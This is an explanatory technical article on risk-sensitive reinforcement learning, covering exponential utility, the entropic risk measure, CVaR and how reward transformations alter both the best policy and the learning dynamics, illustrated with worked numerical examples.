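# How risk-sensitive reward transformations change learning as well as the policy learned

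## Returns, utility functions and the entropic risk measure

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. Standard algorithms aim for the highest average total reward, while risk-sensitive ones also consider how widely the total varies. They usually do this with a reward transformation, an increasing function applied to rewards, totals or prediction errors before the agent learns from them. The agent becomes cautious if the function flattens as it rises, and risk-seeking if it steepens. The transformation also affects how training proceeds, because it changes the numbers the agent uses to adjust its behaviour.

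### Agents, returns and how they learn

At each time step the agent observes a state s (such as the angles of a robot's joints), picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run, and the return R is the sum of its rewards. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) write the standard objective as the expected return over the episodes that the policy and environment produce together. The return is therefore random because of both the agent's random choices and the environment's. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under the current policy.

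The simplest way to improve a policy is the algorithm REINFORCE. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. After an episode, the algorithm changes θ, for every action that the agent took, by

step size × G × ∇ log π(a|s),

where G is the return from that action onwards and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) points towards parameters that make the action more likely. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a positive return pushes the action's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, with a force proportional to the return. Averaged over many episodes, these pushes follow the policy gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Any single push is noisy, because it rests on one sampled return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard remedy: subtract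 a baseline such as V(s) from the return. The baseline does not depend on the action, so the expected gradient stays the same while the noise shrinks. What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the advantage, positive for an action that turned out better than usual and negative for one that turned out worse.

Other algorithms learn the value function itself, one step at a time, from the temporal-difference error

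δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the gap between what the value function predicted and what then happened (s′ is the next state). Take a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance and then ends the episode. If the agent's estimate is 5, a payoff of 10 produces an error of +5 and a payoff of 0 an error of −5. The errors cancel on average and the estimate stays near 5. From an estimate of 3 the errors would be +7 and −3, and the estimate would climb.

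### Utility and certainty equivalents

An agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between this gamble and a sure 5. Most people prefer the sure 5, and decision theory describes such preferences with a utility function u, an increasing function applied to each outcome before averaging. If u is the square root, the outcomes 10 and 0 become 3.16 and 0, which average to 1.58. This is the square root of 2.5, so the agent values the gamble exactly as much as a sure 2.5, its certainty equivalent. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) writes the certainty equivalent of a random outcome X as u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). If u is the square, the outcomes become 100 and 0, which average to 50. The certainty equivalent is then 7.07, so the agent prefers the gamble to a sure 5.

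The square root is concave, meaning its slope falls as the outcome rises, so going from 5 to 10 adds less utility than going from 5 to 0 removes. Every concave utility gives a certainty equivalent at or below the mean, while every convex utility, whose slope rises, gives one at or above it.

Exponential utility covers both cases with one number, the risk parameter β:

u(R) = exp(βR)/β.

The function is concave and levels off towards zero for negative β, and is convex for positive β. Dividing by β keeps it increasing for either sign. Without the division, an agent with negative β would have to minimise the average rather than maximise it. The sign convention for β varies between papers, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes in a footnote, and many control theorists work with costs instead of rewards. Here negative β means risk-averse and positive β means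 risk-seeking.

Exponential utility is distinctive because its risk aversion is the same at every level of return. The usual measure of risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″/u′, compares a utility function's curvature with its slope, and for exponential utility it always equals −β. An agent that has already collected 50 points therefore treats the gamble just as it would with none, and its certainty equivalent rises by exactly 50. With the same 50 points, the square-root agent becomes nearly indifferent to risk, valuing "60 or 50" at about 54.9.

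### The entropic risk measure

The certainty equivalent under exponential utility is the entropic risk measure:

ρ_β(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, point out that the logarithm and the factor 1/β only rescale the result, so a policy maximises ρ_β exactly when it maximises expected exponential utility. The formula is undefined at β = 0, but its limit there is the mean, so Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, define the objective at zero as the expected return.

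For the gamble of 10 or 0, with mean 5 and variance 25, the formula gives these values:

| β | Entropic risk measure | Mean + (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | −7.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
| −0.1 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.20 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 9.31 | 17.50 |

The middle column runs from the worst outcome to the best. A theorem in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) establishes this in general: ρ_β tends to the worst possible outcome as β goes to minus infinity and to the best as β goes to plus infinity. The core of the proof is short. Suppose an outcome x or something worse has probability p. Then E[exp(βR)] is at least p·exp(βx) for negative β, and taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

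ρ_β(R) ≤ x + log(1/p)/|β|.

As |β| grows, the last term vanishes for any p, but the bound is also informative at moderate β. With β = −0.1, a gamble that pays 0 half the time has a certainty equivalent of at most 6.93, even if it pays a million the other half. Because p enters the bound only through its logarithm, even a very rare disaster limits the certainty equivalent. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance still caps it at 13.8/|β| above the disaster's return.

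### Mean plus variance, and where that reading fails

Authors often explain the entropic risk measure as a trade-off between mean and variance. The derivation takes two lines. For small β,

E[exp(βR)] = 1 + βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²] + terms of order β³.

Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + …, the logarithm is βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²) plus terms of order β³, and division by β leaves

ρ_β(R) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R],

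with an error of order β². Negative β subtracts a share of the variance and positive β adds one. For a return with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Marthe and colleagues note, the formula is exact at any β.

Elsewhere the approximation can be badly wrong. At β = −0.5, the right-hand column of the table gives the gamble a value of −1.25, although its worst outcome is 0. An agent using the approximation would therefore refuse a free gamble that pays 10 or nothing. The exact measure is never below the worst outcome. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, state that the approximation holds when the product of the risk parameter and the variance is small. Outside such conditions, Smith and Chapman (2021) argue in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, one can say only that the objective combines infinitely many moments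 of the distribution (its mean, variance, skew and so on), which makes β hard to interpret and choose.

Whether β is small also depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the agent's attitude to risk as doubling β. At β = −0.1, doubling the stakes to 20 or 0 gives a certainty equivalent of 5.66, well below twice the original 3.80. A value of β therefore means little without the range of returns.

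### The dual form: an adversary or a helper

The entropic risk measure has a second expression, in which an ordinary average takes the place of the exponential but the probabilities are no longer the true ones. Let P be the true distribution of outcomes and Q any other. The relative entropy D(Q‖P), also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q departs from P. Noorani and colleagues give the identity for both signs:

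- for β < 0, ρ_β(R) = minimum over Q of E_Q[R] + D(Q‖P)/|β|;
- for β > 0, ρ_β(R) = maximum over Q of E_Q[R] − D(Q‖P)/β.

With negative β, the agent evaluates its policy as if an adversary had shifted the probabilities towards bad outcomes, subject to a penalty of 1/|β| per unit of relative entropy. When the agent is strongly risk-averse, |β| is large, so the penalty is small and the adversary can shift the probabilities further. With positive β, the same penalty applies, but a helper shifts the probabilities towards good outcomes.

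In the gamble with β = −0.1, the adversary's best move cuts the probability of the 10 from 0.50 to 0.27. This lowers the average to 2.69 and adds a penalty of 1.11, which gives the 3.80 in the table. Removing the 10 altogether would lower the average to zero but add a penalty of 6.93, so the adversary stops well before that. In general, the best Q multiplies each outcome's true probability by exp(βR) and rescales the results to sum to one. The same weights appear in the gradient from which a risk-sensitive agent learns.

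The identity also explains why risk aversion can protect against a wrong model of the world. If the true distribution lies within relative entropy ε of the training distribution, the expected return is at least ρ_β(R) − ε/|β|. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* apply the identity one step at a time, which turns the control problem into a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities of the next state. When the identity is applied to whole episodes, the opponent can choose a Q that differs from P in the agent's action probabilities as well as in the environment's randomness.

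### Conditional value at risk

The main rival measure ignores good outcomes entirely. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. An equivalent formula, convenient for optimisation, is

CVaR_α(R) = maximum over η of η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)],

where the best η is the return that marks off the worst fraction α. For the gamble, CVaR is 0 at any α up to one half, 3.33 at α = 0.75 and 5 at α = 1. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would leave CVaR at one half untouched, whereas the entropic risk measure at β = −0.1 would rise from 3.80 to 6.93. CVaR also scales with the units of reward, and "the average of the worst 5% of episodes" is easier to explain to an engineer than β = −0.1.

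Under exponential utility, the rewards already collected multiply every future prospect by the same factor, because the exponential of a sum is a product. These rewards therefore drop out of the comparison between actions, and an algorithm can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state, as it would for expected return. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that, among risk measures of the return, only the entropic one permits this recursion. CVaR is much harder to optimise over many steps because a policy that maximises it generally has to keep track of the reward so far, which enlarges the set of states the algorithm must handle.

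When the entropic risk measure is applied once to a discounted return, the risk parameter must shrink to βγ^t after t steps, so the agent becomes less risk-sensitive about later events. Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead keep β fixed and apply the certainty equivalent again at every step. This "nested" criterion is a different objective, so theorems about one criterion do not automatically apply to the other. For a given policy, however, the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to |β| as β approaches zero.

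### From Howard and Matheson to reinforcement learning

Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea of utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms in the 1940s. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied exponential utility to sequential decisions. They assumed a known model of the environment and showed how to compute the policy with the highest certainty equivalent, using backward recursion for tasks of fixed length and repeated policy improvement for endless ones. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit them with the name "risk-sensitive". Within a year, Jacobson applied the idea in control theory, solving the case of linear systems with quadratic costs, and Whittle and colleagues later extended it to systems the controller only partly observes.

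None of this involved learning from experience. Wang and Chapman credit a 1994 paper by Heger with introducing such risk measures to machine learning. *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) then presented a risk-sensitive version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from sampled transitions, and proved that this version converges to the right answer. Policy-gradient versions followed, including *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019). The objective is now a common choice for risk-aware agents, but Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, say that policy-gradient methods for it make high-variance and numerically unstable updates, which has limited them to simple tasks.

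Their complaint is about the learning, and it could hold even if the objective is sensible. Which policy maximises the objective depends only on β and on the returns that each policy can produce. The learning dynamics, meaning the sequence of policies that an algorithm passes through on the way to that policy, are a separate question. For example, adding 100 to every return leaves the ranking of policies under exponential utility unchanged. But at β = −0.1 it shrinks every utility by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and shrinks the gradient of expected utility by the same factor. An algorithm with a fixed step size that learned well before would now hardly change its policy.

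## When a reward transformation changes the best policy

Unlike a constant added to every return, a change in β can move the best policy itself. Put the gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance next to a sure 4. The risk-neutral agent gambles, because the gamble's mean is 5. At β = −0.1 the gamble's certainty equivalent is only 3.80, so the agent takes the 4. The switch happens where both options have the same expected utility:

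(1 + exp(10β))/2 = exp(4β).

Apart from the trivial β = 0, the solution is β ≈ −0.082. Agents with β on opposite sides of this value should behave differently even after unlimited training with a perfect algorithm. Comparing their learning curves therefore confounds learning speed with the difficulty of two different goals.

Larger tasks have the same structure. Marthe and colleagues prove that with finitely many states, actions and steps, the best policy is constant in β except at a finite number of breakpoints. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, each breakpoint almost surely changes the best action in just one state at one time step. They also give a minimum distance to the nearest breakpoint. For a one-step choice with rewards between −1 and 1, if the best action's certainty equivalent exceeds the runner-up's by g, the best action stays the same for every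 risk parameter within |β|g/2 of the current β. Dividing the payoffs above by 10 moves the switch to β ≈ −0.82. At β = −1 the lead is 0.02, so the guarantee covers only the range from −1.01 to −0.99, even though the best action stays the same until β rises to about −0.82.

### Tasks with the same best policy for every β

In some tasks every increasing transformation of the return selects the same policy. This happens when one policy's returns stochastically dominate those of all others, meaning that for every threshold x it is at least as likely as any other policy to earn more than x. For a smooth utility u and returns between m and M,

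E[u(R)] = u(m) + ∫ u′(x) P(R > x) dx, with x running from m to M.

Since u′ is positive, a higher chance of exceeding any threshold can only raise expected utility, so a 60% chance of 10 beats a 50% chance of 10 at every β.

Tasks without randomness always meet the condition. Each sequence of actions has a single return, and the sequence with the highest return dominates the rest. A policy that randomises between sequences cannot improve on the best one.

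In success-or-failure tasks, transforming the return with an increasing utility function u does not change which policies are best. If the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, expected utility is u(0) + p(u(1) − u(0)). There are no intermediate returns for the curvature of u to affect, so the best policy is always the one most likely to succeed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every policy that always succeeds is optimal, whether it repeats one correct answer or spreads its choices over all of them. Training at two values of β could therefore produce different policies that are both optimal, so an experimenter should compare their success rates rather than their behaviour.

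If an experiment leaves out risk-seeking agents, a weaker condition is enough to keep the best policy unchanged. For example, if the sure payment rises from 4 to 6, no negative β changes the choice, because a risk-averse agent never values the gamble above its mean of 5. The agent switches to the gamble only when β rises above about +0.082.

### Restricted policies and entropy bonuses

These results assume that the agent can adopt any policy. Suppose a deterministic task offers one route worth 10 and another worth 4, but the agent's policy must act at random half the time on the better route, where a random action earns nothing. The better route is now an even gamble between 10 and 0, so β can again affect which route is best. Neural networks impose subtler limits of this kind, because changing a parameter to improve one decision may worsen another.

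According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), several common algorithms for training language models with right-or-wrong rewards maximise the average over questions of some function h(p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p itself. For rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers, h(p) is close to log p, and for GRPO it is close to arcsin √p. A model able to answer every question correctly would maximise all of these averages at once, but when a model can't do that, the best policy can depend on h. Suppose it can reach either 0.9 and 0.1 on two questions, or 0.45 on both. The uneven result has the higher average probability (0.50 against 0.45), but the even result has the higher average logarithm (−0.80 against −1.20).

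The results also assume that the objective contains no bonus for randomness. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices, or penalise the relative entropy between the policy and a reference policy. The optimum then balances utility against the extra term, and β alters the terms of that trade. For right-or-wrong rewards, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that the best policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by

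e^w/(1 − c + c·e^w),

where c is the reference policy's success rate and w the weight on success relative to the penalty. Under exponential utility with a unit penalty, w is the utility gap between success and failure, (e^β − 1)/β. With c = 0.2, the best policy succeeds 28% of the time at β = −2, 40% at β = 0 and 86% at β = 2. Without the penalty, it would succeed every time at all three values.

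### Transforming each reward instead of the return

Many implementations transform each reward as it arrives and add up the results, rather than transforming the whole return as above. This is a different objective. Suppose one plan earns 9 and then 0, and another earns 4 and then 4, both with certainty. The first plan has the higher total, 9 to 8, and it stays ahead when the square root is applied to the totals, at 3 to 2.83. When the square root is applied to each reward before adding, the second plan wins by 4 to 3. Exponential utility applied to each reward also favours the second plan for any β below about −0.05. A concave function applied to each reward therefore penalises uneven rewards over time even when there is no risk.

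A per-step exponential can also distort the length of episodes. At β = −0.1 it turns a reward of zero into −10, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. The shifted version (exp(βr) − 1)/β maps zero to zero, which removes this incentive, though the preference for evenly spread rewards remains.

Clipping is a blunter per-step transformation. Early deep reinforcement learning agents for Atari games limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to stabilise training. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) points out that such an agent gets the same reward for hitting one pin in Bowling as for hitting all ten. In a one-throw version of the game, any policy that always hits at least one pin would be optimal under the clipped reward.

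Per-step rewards can still add up to a transformation of the whole return if each one is the change in utility at that step. The agent then receives u(R_t) − u(R_{t−1}), where R_t is the total original reward through step t. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and these rewards sum to the final utility minus the initial utility. The uneven plan earns 3 and the even plan 2.83, which are the utilities of their total returns.

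*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction with the logarithm. In its betting game, an agent repeatedly stakes a fraction F of its wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50% of the stake or losing 40% of it. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round, so a risk-neutral agent does best by staking everything (F = 1). Expected log wealth grows by ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²) per round, which is highest at F = 0.25.

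Agents were trained on each signal with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and each resulting policy was run 100 times for 1,000 rounds. Median final wealth was 0.00025 with raw rewards and 5,645 with log differences. The transformation changed which policy was best, and the raw-reward agent had not failed at its own task. Its mean wealth over a million further runs was about 48,010, compared with 15,883 for the log-trained policy over its 100 runs.

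### One certainty equivalent or one at every step

With discounting, the best policy can also depend on whether the agent uses the nested criterion or the static one, which takes a single certainty equivalent of the whole return. Because the static criterion's effective risk parameter shrinks to βγ^t after t steps, its best policy may have to change over time even if the task stays the same.

Suppose an agent chooses between the gamble and the sure 4 at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1. The effective parameter starts at −0.1 and shrinks to −0.09, then −0.081. The gamble becomes the better choice once the parameter is closer to zero than −0.082, so the best static policy takes the sure 4 twice and gambles from then on. With β = −1, it would take the sure 4 for 24 steps before its first gamble.

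Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if solving it again at a later stage confirms the original plan. This problem is not time-consistent, because an agent that solved it again at the third step, with the same β = −0.1, would go back to the sure 4.

The pattern in this example holds for any task with finitely many states and actions. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove that some best policy settles into a fixed rule after finitely many steps, and that when β is close enough to zero, a fixed rule is best from the start. Jaquette stated the first result in the 1970s, but Bäuerle and colleagues found parts of the original proof hard to verify and supplied a new one. In practice, a network that observes only the current state, and not the time, may be unable to represent the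 best static policy. Training then searches a restricted class of policies, with the consequences described above.

Without discounting, the effective risk parameter stays constant over time, so a fixed rule can again be best. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that guarantees this when every policy eventually ends the episode and risk aversion is weak enough. Stronger risk aversion can make the certainty equivalent minus infinity. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step and continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the average total reward is −10, but the expectation of exp(βR) diverges once 0.9·exp(|β|) reaches 1, at β ≈ −0.105. If this happens under every policy, they all have a certainty equivalent of minus infinity, and the objective can't rank them.

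The nested criterion keeps β fixed, so in the repeated choice it selects the sure 4 at every step. That policy is worth 40 by the static measure, while the policy that switches to gambling is worth 43.8. But the nested criterion is much simpler to optimise. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove, for both signs of β, that its value update is a contraction, meaning that if two value functions differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one update. The proof uses two properties of the certainty equivalent: it never falls when outcomes improve, and adding a constant to every outcome changes it by that constant. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, and acting greedily on that function gives a best policy that stays fixed over time.

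They also show that, for a given policy, a risk-averse agent's nested value never exceeds its static value, because the static risk parameter shrinks over time while the nested one does not. The inequality reverses for a risk-seeking agent. The two values are equal when the transitions and the policy are both deterministic.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) prove that, for risk-averse agents, the nested value of every policy that stays fixed over time is a lower bound on that policy's static certainty equivalent. The nested optimum has the highest such bound, but not necessarily the highest static value.

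In their counterexample, the agent alternates between making a choice and receiving a reward of 4 or 0. Option A gives an even chance of the 4, while option B gives 0.5 immediately but lowers the chance of the 4 to one in four. At β = −1 and with γ close to 1, a round is worth about 0.68 under A and 0.78 under B, so the nested criterion selects B. But A has the higher average reward per round, 2 compared with 1.5, and as γ approaches 1 the static criterion gives equal weight to every risk parameter between −1 and 0. A is then the better policy under the static criterion, and its lead in total certainty equivalent grows without limit.

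The disagreement is much smaller in tasks that end. Thoppe and colleagues show that the best values under the two criteria differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ when rewards are never negative and every policy eventually finishes the episode.

### Reshaping learning while keeping the objective

Other researchers wanted to change the numbers an agent learns from without changing the best policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced an update that lowers the estimated values of inferior actions, and derived conditions under which such updates preserve the best policies.

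Pohlen and colleagues replaced reward clipping with a compression of the values. Where an ordinary agent would store an action's value Q, theirs stores h(Q), with

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

At each update, the agent applies the inverse of h to the next state's stored value, adds the reward, and applies h to the result. In a deterministic task, the stored values converge to h of the correct values. Because h is increasing, the action with the highest stored value is still the best one.

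This guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random, because the agent averages numbers that h has already compressed. The gamble of 10 or 0 has a stored value of 1.21, the average of 2.42 and 0, while the sure 4 has a stored value of 1.28. The agent takes the 4, so an update meant only to stabilise learning has made it risk-averse.

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem directly. With a low discount factor, the difference in value between the best action and the next best becomes minute in states far from a reward, while it remains large in states nearby. Storing the logarithm of the values evens out these differences. To avoid undervaluing gambles, the algorithm uses two step sizes. It first averages sampled outcomes on the ordinary scale, and only then takes the logarithm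 and averages again across updates. With this correction, the stored values converge to the logarithms of the correct ones even when the environment is random. The order of operations makes the difference: averaging random outcomes before the transformation preserves the risk-neutral objective, while averaging them afterwards generally replaces it with a risk-sensitive one.

### The fixed-optimum test

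The same researchers ran an experiment whose design could also be used to study risk-sensitive rewards. Their task was a chain of 50 states in which always moving left is the best policy at every discount factor. They scored a policy 1 if it moved left in every state and 0 otherwise, and removed the effects of exploration by updating every action in every state in turn. Agents that stored a separate value for each state did well at all discount factors, but agents that shared values between neighbouring states failed when the discount factor was too low. Since the best policy was the same at every discount factor and every agent could represent the correct values, the failures must have come from the learning process.

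An experiment can apply this design to risk by training agents at several values of β on a task whose best policy does not depend on β. Any difference in the results can then be attributed to learning. Deterministic tasks and success-or-failure tasks are natural candidates if the policy class contains the best policy and the objective has no entropy bonus. The score should be the untransformed return or the success rate, because utilities at different β are on different scales. The step size also needs to be tuned separately for each β. Otherwise, differences in the results may reflect only that the transformation shrank or enlarged the updates.

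An experiment by Jonnalagadda and colleagues comes close to this test, although they designed it for another purpose. In CliffWalking, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Its moves are deterministic, so the shortest route, along the edge, is best at every β. After training with a risk-sensitive form of Q-learning, the agents' routes averaged 20.5 steps at β = −0.01 and 15.5 at β = +0.01. Even a risk-averse agent gains nothing from a longer route, because it can follow the edge without slipping. The difference therefore suggests an effect on learning, but the evidence is modest because the experiment used only five training runs per setting and 20 features to represent the grid.

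The paper's own actor-critic algorithm gave a similar ordering, with 17.0 steps at β = −0.01, 15.5 at zero and 15.0 at +0.01, but here the best policy may also have changed. The algorithm's value estimates include a term for the entropy of the next state, and this entropy is positive whenever the policy randomises, even on a deterministic grid. After division by β, the term becomes a bonus of about 100γ per unit of entropy at β = −0.01 and a penalty of the same size at +0.01.

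## How the transformation reweights what the agent learns from

In CliffWalking the shortest route is best at every β, yet agents trained at different β settled on different routes. Such differences can arise because an exponential transformation changes how much the same episode contributes to the gradient of the objective, and so how much it changes the policy.

### The gradient of the entropic objective

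Let a policy with parameters θ produce the episode τ with probability P(τ) and return R. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, so

∇ρ_β = (1/β) ∇E[exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)].

The expectation is a sum over episodes of P(τ)·exp(βR), in which only P depends on θ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, its gradient is again an expectation, which the agent can estimate from the episodes it samples:

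∇E[exp(βR)] = E[exp(βR) ∇log P(τ)].

log P(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's transitions. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so ∇log P(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the actions taken, and the agent needs no model of the environment. Each episode contributes this sum to the gradient, multiplied by the weight (1/β)·exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)].

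The last step subtracts the constant 1/β from every weight as a baseline, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. What remains is the risk-sensitive advantage:

A_β(R) = (1/β)(exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)] − 1).

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models, where an episode is one response to a prompt and R is its reward r. As β approaches zero, the advantage becomes the usual R − E[R]. In the dual form, the adversary or helper multiplies an episode's probability by the same ratio, exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)]. A risk-averse agent therefore learns from its own episodes as if the adversary had chosen how often each one occurs.

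Suppose the returns 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely. The advantages are:

| Return | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.51 | −5.00 | −1.96 |
| 5 | +1.55 | 0.00 | −1.55 |
| 10 | +1.96 | +5.00 | +3.51 |

The risk-averse learner gives a return of 5 almost the same advantage as a return of 10 and reacts mainly to the 0. Its advantages can never exceed 1/|β|, here 2, but they can be far more negative. If the worst return has probability p, its advantage approaches −(1/p − 1)/|β| when the other returns are far better. The limits are reversed for the risk-seeking learner, whose advantages can never fall below −1/β but can be very large for a rare, excellent episode.

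Granados and Pacheco prove a state-by-state formula for the gradient in tasks with many steps. V_β(s) is the certainty equivalent of the return from state s onwards, and Q_β(s,a) is the same quantity once the agent has taken action a. The formula weights each action by (1/β)·exp(β(Q_β(s,a) − V_β(s))). It weights each state in proportion to how often the agent would visit it if the adversary or helper had shifted both the environment's transitions and the agent's own choices. With negative β, most of the gradient comes from states on the way to poor returns.

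### The same maximiser with a different gradient

Many algorithms drop the logarithm and maximise (1/β)E[exp(βR)] instead. Noorani and colleagues do so because a logarithm outside the expectation makes it hard to learn from single sampled transitions. The best policy stays the same, but the gradients are not equal:

∇(1/β)E[exp(βR)] = E[exp(βR)] · ∇ρ_β = exp(βρ_β) · ∇ρ_β.

The gradients of the exponential and entropic objectives point the same way at every θ, but their lengths differ by a factor that depends on how good the policy already is. As an agent's certainty equivalent rises from 20 to 60, the exponential gradient shrinks by a factor of about 55 relative to the entropic gradient at β = −0.1, and grows by the same factor at β = +0.1. With a fixed step size, the exponential objective can therefore slow a risk-averse agent down as it improves and make a risk-seeking one overshoot. The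 entropic advantage avoids this because a constant added to every return cancels in the ratio.

### A task with only success and failure

The effect on learning is easiest to see when the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best policy then has p = 1 at every β. Here E[exp(βR)] = 1 + p(e^β − 1), so

ρ_β = (1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)),

and its slope in p is

(e^β − 1) / (β(1 + p(e^β − 1))).

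The slope is the difference between the advantage of a success and that of a failure. It measures how much a small increase in the success rate raises the objective.

| | β = −4 | β = 0 | β = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at p = 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 | 8.7 |
| Slope at p = 0.50 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Slope at p = 0.99 | 8.7 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Time from 1% to 50% success | 418 | 108 | 30 |
| Time from 50% to 99% success | 30 | 108 | 418 |

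A certain failure is worth 0 and a certain success is worth 1 at every β, so the slope always averages 1 between p = 0 and p = 1. Changing β only makes the slope larger at some success rates and smaller at others. At β = −4, it exceeds the risk-neutral slope only when the success rate is above about 77%.

The times in the table also require a policy and an update rule. Take a policy with one parameter θ and success probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function, whose derivative is p(1 − p). Under exact gradient flow, θ moves continuously at a rate equal to the gradient, with no sampling noise. The gradient in θ is the slope times p(1 − p), and a second factor p(1 − p) converts movement in θ into movement in p:

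dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² × slope.

Integrating dt = dp/(p²(1 − p)² × slope) gives the time each learner takes to reach a given success rate p. The risk-averse learner improves slowly at first, but quickly once its success rate is high. After 200 time units it succeeds only 2% of the time, while the risk-neutral learner has reached 99% and the risk-seeking one 97%. All three are heading for the same policy, so the optimum doesn't explain these differences.

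When the probability of success is p = 0.01, a single success has an advantage of 0.25 for the risk-averse learner, 0.99 for the risk-neutral one and 8.6 for the risk-seeking one. The risk-averse learner's advantages are capped at 1/|β|, which limits how much it learns from a lucky success. At p = 0.99, the rare event is a failure, and the risk-averse learner gives it an advantage of −8.6.

The exact times depend on the update rule. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyses a different idealisation, in which each update changes the response probabilities directly, subject to a penalty on relative entropy. The success rate p on a task then grows in proportion to the task's weight times p(1 − p), rather than p²(1 − p)². With the entropic slope as the weight and a penalty coefficient of 1, the climb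 from 1% to 50% takes 16.0 time units at β = −4, 4.6 at β = 0 and 3.1 at β = +4. The order is the same, but the slowest climb takes 5 times as long as the fastest, down from 14 times.

### How much of this is only a step size

On a single success-or-failure task, step-size tuning largely explains the differences in the table, since a learner whose gradient is four times too small can use a step size four times larger. Any increasing function h(p) has the gradient h′(p)∇p, which points the same way as ∇p however many parameters the policy has. Exact gradient flow therefore passes through the same sequence of policies at every β, but at different speeds. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* likewise notes that with a single question, every choice of h gives an identical problem. A step size inversely proportional to h′(p) would give every learner the risk-neutral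 learning curve.

Changing the step size by a constant factor can't make the risk-averse learner match the risk-neutral learner's speed in both halves of the climb. Quadrupling it reduces the time the risk-averse learner takes to reach 50% from 418 units to 105, close to the risk-neutral learner's 108. But the second half then takes under 8 units, about 14 times faster than the risk-neutral learner, and learning this fast may be unstable with discrete steps and sampling noise.

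Without the logarithm, the exponential objective on this task is (1/β)(1 + p(e^β − 1)), which is linear in the success rate p. Its slope is 0.245 at β = −4 and 13.4 at β = +4. Because the slope is constant for each β, retuning the learning rate once removes the difference completely, and there is no slow start followed by a fast finish. Two papers could therefore both report "exponential utility at β = −4" but show quite different learning curves if only one used the logarithm.

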